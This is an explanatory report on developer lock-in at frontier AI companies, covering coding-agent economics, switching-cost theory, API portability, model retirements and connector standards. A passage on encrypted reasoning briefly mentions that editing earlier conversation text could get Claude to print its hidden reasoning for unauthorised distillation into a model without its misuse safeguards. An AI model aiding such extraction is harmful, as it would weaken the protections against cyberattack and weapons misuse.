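# Developer-tool lock-in at frontier AI companies, and what it means for their safety and mission claims

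## The developer business and the missions of the companies behind it

Developer lock-in occurs when a programmer or software company would rather leave its AI provider but stays because it would have to spend or give up too much to switch. Economists call everything a customer must spend or give up the switching cost. The providers discussed here are the frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. The two most relevant here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Both say their purpose is to benefit humanity, and both compete hard for software developers' business.

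Developers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than most other workers, and their demand may not be typical. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that companies may build more software when it gets cheaper to produce, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster may just have less work left.

### From the editor to the model and back

Suppose a developer learns that a login page rejects names with accents. The developer opens a coding agent in their code editor and asks it in one sentence to find and fix the bug. A coding agent is a product in which a model reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little supervision.

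The model takes in text and puts out text. To open a file or run a test, it needs the harness, the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The harness combines the developer's request with standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and often a file of house rules that the team keeps alongside its code. *Deepdive* (Orosz, 2026), a newsletter report on how ten technology companies choose their tools, describes a start-up that keeps its rules in two such files, which its coding agents and code-review tool all read.

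The harness then sends the bundle to the provider's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. A key sent with the bundle identifies the account to bill. The provider's servers check the key, screen the request against the company's rules on harmful use, and pass it to a model running in a data center. The model generates its reply one token at a time, each a piece of text a few characters long, and providers charge by the token.

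The first reply is more likely to be an instruction to open the file that handles logins than the fix itself. The harness opens the file on the developer's machine, adds the contents to the conversation and sends everything back. The next replies may be instructions to search, then edit one line, then run the tests. The harness carries out each one and returns the result. The loop stops when a reply contains no instruction. The developer then reads the changes and keeps or discards them.

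This loop uses a great many tokens, because the model retains nothing between requests and the harness normally sends the whole conversation again each time. Say the first bundle is 20,000 tokens long, each round adds 2,000, and the job takes 30 rounds. The harness sends

30 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,470,000 tokens,

even though the conversation never grows past 80,000. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens sent, that comes to $7.35, before any charge for what the model writes. Providers soften the blow with a discount on text they processed a moment ago. If repeated text costs a tenth of the full price, the same job comes to about $1.10. A 500-token question to a chatbot, at the same price, costs a quarter of a cent. One programmer with an agent can therefore be worth hundreds of casual users to a company that sells tokens.

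### Where the money goes

For a first-party tool, one made by the same company as the model, the developer or employer pays that company directly, through either a monthly subscription or a charge per token. For an outside tool, the developer pays the toolmaker, which then pays the model provider for the tokens. An engineer at one 900-person company told Orosz that in early 2026 GitHub Copilot cost $40 per developer per month, Cursor about $65 and Claude's team plan about $150.

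Big customers often buy through a cloud company instead. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). These three companies collect a platform fee on the sales and rent Anthropic the computers that answer customers' requests. They also invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

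Compute is the largest expense. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure equaled 48 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251 percent in early 2025. That spending covers both training new models and serving requests, so part of what a developer pays for the login fix helps fund the next Claude.

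Some of the money Anthropic earns from Cursor can go back to Cursor's owner, SpaceX. Cursor pays Anthropic for tokens when a user picks a Claude model, and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. Fried puts the expected rental payments at up to $3.1 billion a month, under a deal that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

### The tools and their owners

As recently as 2024, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT drew more mentions in Orosz's survey of developers than all other AI tools combined. Copilot began as a kind of autocomplete for programmers and comes from GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft bought in 2018. It still has the advantage of a familiar seller. Two of the companies in Orosz's report started with Copilot largely because they already bought their office software from Microsoft.

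Cursor is a code editor built around AI, made by the start-up Anysphere. It became known for offering models from several providers side by side. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reports that SpaceX completed an all-stock purchase of Anysphere on August 14, 2026, at an implied value of $60 billion. SpaceX, a rocket company, already had an AI business because it had taken over Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, earlier in the year. Cursor also trains models and wants to train better ones. AI runs on chips called GPUs, and Cursor expects SpaceX to give it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", according to Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*.

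The AI companies make the other main tools themselves. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. The company says it can plan, write, test, debug and commit code "across production-scale codebases" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). OpenAI's equivalent is Codex. Google has Gemini CLI, which runs in the text window where programmers type commands, and in November 2025 it added Antigravity, an editor for directing agents.

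Anthropic sells components as well as finished tools. Its Claude Platform gives outside developers building blocks for their own applications, which Anthropic tells investors are "the same ones we use to build our own applications". Anthropic therefore supplies companies whose products compete with Claude Code. After the Cursor sale, every tool named here belongs to a company that trains its own models.

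### How large the business is

Anthropic's finances are now fairly public because it had to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, for its share sale in November 2026. According to Rijo's account of the filing, revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the first quarter alone exceeded all of 2025. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter, when growth was about 144 percent. The company also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million.

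It is harder to tell how much of this comes from coding, because customers use both Anthropic's metered services and its subscriptions for code and for everything else. The best starting point is a figure from February 2026, reported in IT Pro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research*. Anthropic then put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion, or about 18 percent of the company's total run rate of $14 billion.

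That figure is old and best read as a minimum, because it leaves out all the coding that reaches Claude through the API from other companies' tools. Two customers, both unnamed in the filing, each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). If either sells a coding tool, the true share would be a good deal higher. Office workers seem to add less revenue than their numbers would suggest, since the filing puts the average spending of Claude Enterprise users who don't code at under $75 a month, according to Rijo. Coding probably brought in well over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, but nobody outside the company can work out the exact share from these figures.

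OpenAI has not disclosed its finances in the same way. In late September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, citing people familiar with the finances, put its annual recurring revenue, also a yearly projection from current sales, at nearly $70 billion. By November the figure was about $50 billion, a revision that Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes partly to a different accounting treatment. Revenue for a completed quarter is a safer comparison. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in about $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion. Its operating loss that quarter was roughly as large as its revenue, at about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

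Coding was a small part of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates Codex's annualized revenue at $1 billion in January 2026, behind Cursor at $2 billion. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief had put the company's total for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Codex would therefore account for at most 5 percent of the total, though that share excludes revenue from API customers who write code.

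The share has probably risen since. Drawing on a CNBC report, 赵 writes in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度* that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, told staff in the summer that the company had trailed Anthropic in coding and had to catch up. Management listed Codex among the three sources of the company's faster growth, according to the same article. Blake reports that business customers of all kinds supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. By November, OpenAI was using Codex as a selling point in its contest with Anthropic for corporate clients, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), which cites Reuters.

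Anthropic depends more on developers than OpenAI does. OpenAI has a huge consumer business and has begun to sell advertising, while Anthropic sells no ads and would be hurt sooner if many programmers left. If the need for developers' money distorts a company's judgment, the effect should be easiest to find at Anthropic.

### What the companies say they are for

OpenAI's 2018 charter states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Writing software is economically valuable work, so by this definition a better coding agent is a step toward AGI. The charter does not settle whether it is also a step toward benefiting all of humanity.

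Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. Directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation.

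The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each of the three interests. A board that delays a profitable model for safety's sake can say it has balanced them, and so can a board that releases the model on time because the revenue will pay for safety research. So neither the stated purpose nor the duty to balance shows how a company will act when a safeguard would drive customers away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, complains that Anthropic wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This complaint is about the tone of a document written for investors, and the company's conduct is better evidence of how it will treat safety.

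The need to win and keep developers could support these aims, distort them, or have little effect. Money from coding tools could pay for safety research and give a careful company more influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. But the same need could push a company to release a model before it is ready, or to relax a safeguard that annoys paying programmers. The tools business may also change little, because developers switch tools easily or because executives make these decisions on other grounds.

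## How switching costs work

How easily developers switch tools depends on what a move would require of them and what they would gain from it. Economists worked out most of this logic in the 1980s and 1990s, usually using banks, airlines and phone companies as examples, and it applies fairly well to coding tools.

Switching costs come from investments that only work with the current seller and that the customer would have to repeat with a new one, as Farrell and Klemperer explain in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006). A team that has spent a week getting good at Claude Code has made such an investment. Its monthly subscription fee doesn't count, because the team would also pay for a replacement tool.

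### What a customer has to pay for twice

*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) sorts switching costs into learning costs, transaction costs and "artificial" costs that firms create, for example by offering discounts for repeat purchases. For software, it helps to separate the technical work of switching from the problem of moving data.

Learning costs are the hours programmers lose before they are as quick with the new tool as they were with the old one. Farrell and Klemperer point out that these costs are unusual because a customer who has learned both products can go back to the first without having to learn it again.

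Technical costs come from changing the customer's own software and checking that it still works. A company that calls one provider's API may have to alter the code that sends the requests, reconnect its tools and set up new permissions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, also includes among these costs the prompt libraries and in-house tests that customers have tuned to one model's behavior. A company that returns to its old provider has to repeat much of this work, since the provider will probably have replaced its model in the meantime.

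Contractual costs include cancellation penalties, prepaid credit and loyalty discounts. Shapiro and Varian's *Lock 'em Up!* gives the example of a flier who has 15,000 airline miles, needs 25,000 for a free ticket, and loses them all by not flying enough before they expire. A rule like this creates no extra work; it only moves money between the flier and the airline. A rival can cancel out the loss, as airlines do when they offer gold status to a competitor's gold members.

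Data-related costs arise when the provider holds something the customer wants to keep, such as conversation history or an agent's memory of past work. *Recognizing Lock-In*, a set of lecture slides, lists stored information and brand-specific training among the switching costs that rise over time. It lists durable equipment as one that falls, since the customer will have to replace the equipment anyway. Coding agents need hardly any equipment on the customer's side, so a customer's switching costs should rise the longer it stays, unless rival tools become more alike.

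A product has network effects when each user gains from other people using it, as with fax machines. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish these from switching costs, which arise when one customer's purchases over time, rather than different customers' purchases, have to fit together. If all of Anthropic's other customers vanished overnight, a team on Claude Code would still face the switching cost of learning Codex in order to leave. The team would also lose a network effect, the add-ons that outsiders write only because Claude has many users. Strong network effects can tip a whole market to one firm. With switching costs alone, Farrell and Klemperer expect a steadier market in which large firms usually lose share to small ones.

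A customer may also stay because it prefers the product, and would do so even if switching were free. From outside, this looks the same as staying to avoid switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that households act as if changing breakfast cereals costs them $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the study. Picking up a different box costs nothing, so most of that $3.43 presumably reflects habit or taste.

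The same problem affects the evidence on AI. Taboga cites mid-2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens there, although they cost several times as much as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which reached about 90 percent of the closed models' performance. Taboga takes this as a sign that users pay for reliability and integration, and to avoid switching costs. But Taboga also says that switching is relatively easy on OpenRouter, so the data are weak evidence of switching costs. Programmers may pay more for closed models simply because the last 10 percent of performance is worth a great deal to them.

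### The decision to stay or leave

Take a customer that uses provider A and is thinking of moving to provider B. Call the switching cost s, in dollars, and count the value and price of each provider over the same stretch of time. The customer stays as long as

value of A − price of A ≥ value of B − price of B − s.

If A and B are equally good, their values cancel out, and the customer stays as long as A costs no more than s extra over the whole period. The relevant period is the time for which the customer expects to benefit from having moved. Spread evenly over those months, the most A can add to B's price is

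largest monthly premium = s ÷ months of expected benefit.

In an invented example, a company has fifty developers, all using A. Moving to B would take each developer 6 hours at $100 an hour, or $30,000 in all. Retesting the company's software with B's model would take another 200 hours, or $20,000, so s is $50,000. If the company expects to benefit from the move for ten months, A can charge up to $5,000 a month more than B before the company gains by leaving. That is $100 per developer, which is large compared with the roughly $150 a month that one company told Orosz it paid for Claude's team plan.

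Now suppose the company expects A to match B's price in two months. Moving would save money for only those two months, so A can charge an extra $25,000 a month, or $500 per developer, and still keep the customer. The extra charges total $50,000 in both cases.

The same arithmetic applies when B's advantage is a better model. Suppose B charges the same price as A but is worth $10,000 a month more to the company. Over ten months the gain is $100,000, and the company should switch. If A is likely to catch up within three months, the gain is at most $30,000, and the company should stay. Frontier companies release new models so often that a customer can reasonably bet on its provider catching up. So although fast progress gives developers more reasons to switch, they have less time to earn back the cost.

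The company is in a better position if half of its developers already use both tools. Only 25 people then have to learn a new one, so the learning cost halves to $15,000, s falls to $35,000 and the ten-month premium drops to $3,500 a month. Using several providers at once is called multi-homing. The company had to give those 25 developers $15,000 worth of time to learn the second tool, and it may be paying for two subscriptions. But if A would otherwise charge the full premium, the company saves $1,500 a month, which covers the training in ten months. Farrell and Klemperer note that customers sometimes take on a second supplier to make the first one compete.

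B can also pay part of the customer's switching cost. *Recognizing Lock-In* gives an example in which changing internet providers costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25. The new provider can cover both costs and still profit if it expects to make $100 from the customer, but not if it expects to make $70. If B offered the fifty-developer company $20,000 in free credit, the company's own switching cost would fall to $30,000 and A's ten-month premium to $3,000.

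These numbers are all less fixed than they appear in the example. *Supplier surfing* (Taylor, 2003), a study of subscription markets such as credit cards and phone service, lets each customer's switching cost vary over time because people are busier at some times than at others. A software company might refuse to consider a new tool in the month before a product launch but be quite easy to win over a month later.

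### Early discounts and later premiums

A provider that expects to earn an extra $50,000 from a customer later has a reason to spend money to win that customer now. In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey, identical firms compete for one customer over two periods and can't commit in advance to their second-period prices.

Suppose it costs any of the firms $100,000 per period to serve the fifty-developer company. In the second period, the firm that already serves the company can charge just under $150,000, because switching to a rival that charges $100,000 would cost the company another $50,000. All the firms expect this, so they bid the first-period price down to $50,000. The company pays about $200,000 over the two periods, the same as if switching were free, and the firms make no extra profit.

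A high price for existing customers doesn't prove that they got a bad deal overall, and a below-cost price for new customers doesn't prove that a firm is trying to drive its rivals out of business. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian cites a 2001 report that HP's printer-supplies division made about $500 million in operating profit on sales of $2.4 billion, while the rest of the company lost $100 million on $9.2 billion. Expensive ink let HP sell printers cheaply, which benefited people who printed very little.

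Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, work out a version for monthly internet service that goes on indefinitely. Competing providers offer each new customer a first-month discount equal to s, then recover it through a monthly markup over cost of

s × r ÷ (1 + r),

where r is the monthly interest rate. With s at $50,000 and interest at 1 percent a month, the markup is about $495. That is far below the $5,000 in the earlier example, because the provider has an unlimited time to earn back its discount and competition leaves it nothing beyond that.

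In Taylor's model, buyers get all the later profit back in advance only if at least three firms compete for their business. At least two outside firms then bid for any customer who is willing to leave, and they cut their opening offers until they have given away everything they expect to earn later. With only two firms, nobody bids against the one firm a departing customer can switch to, and both firms make a profit overall. There are more than two makers of coding agents, but a company that considers only Claude Code and Codex good enough is in effect facing a duopoly.

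Even when many firms compete, their opening discounts may not return all the later profit to customers. Doing so might require a price below zero, and very low prices attract customers who take the offer and leave when it ends. Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms may instead spend the money on advertising and marketing, which leaves buyers worse off without making the firms richer.

It also matters whether a firm can charge new and old customers different prices. It can if it negotiates each contract separately, but a public price list for an API applies to everyone. The firm then has to choose a price between the low one that would attract new customers and the high one that existing customers would tolerate. A firm with many locked-in customers leans toward the high one. In *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer (1992) studied two firms in a market of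 this kind, where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. They found that prices and profits were higher than without switching costs.

Part of the reason is that customers know a firm that wins a lot of business today will have more reason to raise its price later, so they respond less to a price cut now. The effect can reverse if customers expect a price cut to last longer than their current tastes. They then care more about price than they would if switching were free, and firms have to charge less.

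Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, concludes that most models support the popular view that switching costs raise profits, but acknowledges that there is little convincing evidence from real markets and that the limited support comes from laboratory experiments. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of price changes than their size.

How long a firm keeps discounting depends on its market's growth and its own finances. In a fast-growing market, a customer won today is worth more later, so firms should cut prices more. A firm that badly needs cash has an incentive to charge more now. Farrell and Klemperer cite research finding that the most financially strained supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. If AI companies follow the same pattern, coding subscriptions should stay cheap while demand is growing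 quickly and investors are willing to cover losses, and existing customers should start paying more when either condition changes.

The best time for a customer to bargain is before it commits. Varian (1998), in *Managing Lock-In*, advises buyers to ask for compensation at the start, keep a second source, keep control of their data and occasionally move some of their business elsewhere. Varian also warns against partial contracts. A contract may fix the price for two years but leave the provider free to tighten usage limits, slow the service or let support slip. Farrell and Klemperer argue more generally that a seller can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality as well as by raising prices, and that a promise about price does little to protect quality.

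In the stay-or-leave condition, a fall in the value of A has the same effect as a rise in its price. The fifty-developer company would tolerate up to $50,000 of the two combined before leaving. The provider could use that margin to raise its profits or to keep a safeguard that its customers find annoying.

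## What ties software to one provider: APIs, stored state and connectors

Software that only sends a model a question and receives an answer is easy to move to another provider. The customer changes the web address, the API key and the model's name, and adjusts a few lines of code. Most business software also calls tools, stores conversations and relies on the model behaving in a familiar way, and each of these can make leaving more expensive.

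### Prompts, tool calls and caches

A company's prompt, the standing instructions it sends with each request, tends to grow over months as people add lines such as "never promise a delivery date" after the model promises one. The company can easily copy the prompt to another model, but a line that corrects one model's mistake may do nothing for a model that doesn't make it, or may worsen that model's answers. This problem also arises between models from the same provider. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, older models such as o3, which work through a problem before answering, "require different prompts" from GPT models such as GPT-4.1.

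Developers also used to control how varied a model's answers were with a number called the temperature. Anthropic removed this setting and two related ones from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, and its *Model deprecations* advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. Developers now have to use prompt wording for some of what they used to set with a number, which makes it harder to carry over to another model.

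Tool calls are easier to move. The developer gives the model each tool's name, a description and a list of inputs, which are much the same across providers. Providers differ in how they format the call and its result. OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, uses `function_call` and `function_call_output`, while Claude's API uses `tool_use` and `tool_result`. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, uses another layout, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains. One piece of translation code can handle all of a developer's tools, so moving ten takes little more work than moving one.

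Prompt caching lets providers discount repeated text. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's price for cached text as 10 percent of the normal price, with a 25 percent surcharge when the text first enters the cache, and OpenAI's discount as 50 percent. The survey treats caching partly as a way to keep customers, because a long-running workflow builds up material that only one provider can use, and the provider may gain more by keeping that workflow than by passing on the savings immediately.

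This argument is weak for the cache. Providers usually clear cached text after minutes or hours without use, so a departing customer leaves little behind. Refilling the cache for the 80,000-token conversation in the login example would cost about 50 cents, including the surcharge. The argument is stronger for conversations and memory, which can last for years.

Savings from caching can still steer customers toward a less portable interface. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests the Responses API made 40 to 80 percent better use of the cache than Chat Completions, the format that other companies have copied most widely. The Responses format may become more portable, because rivals can copy it too. Parallel, which sells web research to AI developers, already accepts requests in that format and lets customers continue from a stored reply.

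### What the provider keeps

Either the customer or the provider has to store the conversation between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes both options. The customer's software can store the history and send all of it each time, or it can leave the history with OpenAI and send an ID with the new message. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, while conversation objects have no such limit. Leaving the history with OpenAI saves some programming, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens.

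A customer can retrieve a stored conversation if it has the ID. OpenAI's API reference has commands to create, retrieve, update and delete a conversation, but there doesn't seem to be one for listing them all. A company that has lost its IDs may therefore be unable to export its history, which is a problem unless it has saved every message in its own database. Similarly, a company can keep its original files, but it can't take the index that the provider built to search them.

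Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on the customer's own examples, such as past support replies. The customer can reuse the examples elsewhere, but the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers. That seems to be about the strongest tie an API can create, though OpenAI is winding its service down. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model also disappears when OpenAI retires the model it was built on. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, 2027, so a company with a fine-tuned version will lose it eight days after losing the ability to train a replacement at OpenAI. The company could have kept its fine-tuned model if it had started from an open-weight one.

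With a hosted agent, the provider runs the harness and the computer as well as the model. In Google's service, launched in May 2026, customers describe a task, and the agent plans, writes code and manages files on a Linux machine in Google's data center. A customer that leaves can take its instructions and the finished files but has to build or buy a new harness.

A customer also has little say over when the harness changes. On September 17 Google released a new preview version of its hosted Antigravity agent and gave customers 18 days, until October 5, to stop using the old one. Google renamed the `write_file` tool to `write_to_file` and changed the file-editing tool to replace a range of lines instead of the whole file. Customers that only read the agent's final answer had to change one name, but those that ran the tools on their own machines had to rewrite the code behind them.

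### Reasoning that only its maker can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives customers the full text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's API returns an encrypted copy, along with a summary by a different model if the customer wants one. When Claude calls a tool, the customer's software must send the encrypted copy back unchanged so that Claude can continue reasoning. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning, and no other provider can use either company's version. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for customers, returns the models' reasoning as ordinary text.

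Encrypted reasoning ties a customer to the provider during a job, but hardly at all afterward. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, customers strictly need to send Claude's reasoning back only while it is using tools. A support agent that finishes in a minute can use another provider for its next conversation without losing anything. But if a coding agent switches models three hours into a job, the new model can see what the old one did but may have to work out why.

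The same encryption has caused problems when customers move work between sellers of the same model. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records several hours on January 23 when Claude's reasoning from one platform could fail on another. Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API and the Amazon and Google versions. A company that used one platform as a backup for another couldn't rely on switching to it in the middle of a job.

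Later in 2026 Anthropic tightened the rules. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API rejects encrypted reasoning if the customer's software has altered anything before it in the conversation. This check applies to every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to API accounts created since August 31 on several other recent models. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

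Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of encrypted reasoning by editing the text before it. Anthropic argues that a model trained on that output might have Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

The change creates work for outside toolmakers. Many harnesses summarize the older parts of a long conversation to save space. Doing so now triggers an error unless the developer drops the reasoning or switches to a method that Anthropic supports. Claude Code users don't have to do anything. The change makes it hardly any harder to leave Anthropic, because rivals already couldn't read the encrypted reasoning.

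### Moving a support agent

A hypothetical online furniture shop runs its support agent on OpenAI's Responses API and wants to move it to Claude. The agent has 40,000 stored conversations, ten tools and 300 tests.

The shop opens an account with Anthropic, stores a new key, and changes the address and the model name in its software. The first request fails because Anthropic's API uses a different layout. A programmer moves the instructions and messages into the right fields and rewrites the code that reads the reply.

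Eight of the tools, including order lookup and refunds, run on the shop's own computers and stay as they are. The programmer only has to write code to translate Claude's tool calls. The other two tools, web search and file search, belong to OpenAI. Anthropic also offers web search. The agent uses file search to check the returns policy, and OpenAI holds the index of the policy documents, so the shop loads those documents into its own database and builds a new index.

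The shop has kept every conversation ID in its customer records, so a script can download the conversations, turn the messages and tool results into plain text, and discard the encrypted reasoning. Only 500 of the cases are still open. If one of those customers writes again, Claude receives the transcript. The other conversations go into an archive.

The tests are past questions, each with a description of a good answer, so they can be moved as ordinary files. The old model passed 285 of the 300, and Claude passes 240 on its first attempt. Some of the failures are serious, such as offering a refund on a sofa that the customer has owned for three years. In others, the answer is fine but the test requires a phrase that the old model always used. Someone has to separate the two kinds of failure, fix the prompt or the test, and rerun the tests. The shop tries the new agent on a small share of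 customers before switching everyone over.

| Part of the agent | What the shop does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Address, key and model name | Changes them | 4 |
| Request format and tool calls | Writes translation code | 24 |
| File search | Builds a new index | 20 |
| Stored conversations | Exports and converts them | 16 |
| Prompt and tests | Rewrites and reruns them | 60 |
| Trial with real customers | Checks answers and fixes problems | 40 |
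| Privacy and security review | Checks the new supplier | 16 |
| **Total** | | **180** |

The move takes 180 hours, which costs $18,000 at $100 an hour. Changing the address takes 4 of those hours. More than half are spent on the prompt, the tests and the trial, work the shop would need to do even if the two APIs were identical.

A coding agent could cut the total. OpenAI publishes instructions that let Codex move a project to GPT-5.5 automatically, and developers can load the same instructions into other coding agents. A developer could also ask Claude Code to move the shop's software from OpenAI to Anthropic. An agent should do well at changing formats, because running the software shows whether the change worked. It will be less help in deciding how generous the shop should be with refunds.

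Most of this work takes the same time no matter how many people write to the shop. If the shop expects to benefit from the move for ten months, OpenAI can charge it up to $1,800 a month more than Anthropic before leaving pays off. That is a 60 percent premium if Anthropic's bill would be $3,000 a month, but for a big retailer with a similar agent and a $100,000 monthly bill, the same $1,800 is under 2 percent. The technical costs of leaving an API should therefore discourage small customers from leaving more than large ones, unless the large ones have built many more agents.

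### When the provider forces a move

The shop can't avoid all of this work by staying with its provider, because providers regularly retire models and sometimes retire a whole interface. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones.

OpenAI launched the Assistants API in November 2023 for developers who wanted an agent without building all the supporting software themselves. OpenAI stored each conversation as a "thread" and managed the sequence of model replies and tool calls. In March 2025 it introduced the Responses API and said it planned to phase Assistants out. That August, it emailed developers that Assistants would shut down in a year. A customer of the business-software company Zoho shared the email in a help-forum post, *Deprecation Notice*, and asked how the shutdown would affect users of the OpenAI integration and what they should do.

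The Assistants API stopped working on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* maps assistants to prompts, threads to conversations and runs to responses, but developers now have to manage the tool loop in their own code. The command for retrieving threads no longer works, so developers who didn't copy theirs before the deadline have only the messages they saved themselves.

Some developers then had to move again. The new "prompts", which developers created in OpenAI's dashboard, held the instructions, choice of model and tools. On June 3, 2026, almost three months before the Assistants deadline, OpenAI announced that it would retire prompts too, on November 30. It set the same date for closing Agent Builder, its product for designing agents, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

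OpenAI now advises developers to put their prompts in their own code, where they will be easier to take to a rival. That advice would be odd if OpenAI aimed to hold as much of its customers' work as possible. Microsoft, by contrast, retired the version of the Assistants API it sold on the same day as OpenAI and directed customers to its own Foundry Agents service, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026).

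The notice that customers get before a model disappears varies a good deal.

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | Claude Opus 4.5, November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |
| Google | On Google Cloud, the period in its terms of service | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 18 to June 1, 2026 |

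The stated minimum notice periods are only a rough guide to how long users get before a model is retired. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months. Anthropic gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it has set since December of that year. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is November 9, 2027.

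Google's practice is less predictable. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* shows that one set of programming tools got a full year's deprecation period. But Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and replaced it on October 8, even though its introductory price was supposed to last until December 31.

Requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, whereas Google automatically redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Redirecting keeps the customer's software running, but on a model the customer may never have tested. If the software is an agent that can issue refunds, mistakes by the untested model could cost the customer more than an obvious failure would.

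Forced moves weaken lock-in in one respect, because customers have to do some work even if they stay. Suppose OpenAI retires the furniture shop's model. Checking the replacement would take 80 hours, and moving to Anthropic would take 180. Leaving would take only 100 hours more than staying, so the extra cost of switching would fall from $18,000 to $10,000, and a rival would have a better chance of winning the shop's business.

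### Connectors and open standards

A connector links an AI application to another service, such as a calendar, a database or a company's support tickets. Without a shared standard, a business with four AI applications and ten services could need 40 connectors. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, lets each application and each service support one common format, which reduces the number to 14 MCP implementations.

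The AI application, called the host, connects to an MCP server, a small program that sits in front of the service. The host requests a list of available tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and inputs. The host passes this list to the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The furniture shop could put its eight in-house tools behind one MCP server and use them from Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor.

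Two other standards cover written instructions. AGENTS.md is a plain text file of instructions for coding agents, kept with the software project they work on. The format has no required fields, and an agent working in a subfolder follows the nearest copy. SKILL.md describes how to do a particular kind of task, such as preparing a weekly sales report, and sits in a folder with any scripts the task needs. To save tokens, an agent first loads only the name and short description at the top of the file, then reads the rest when a task requires it.

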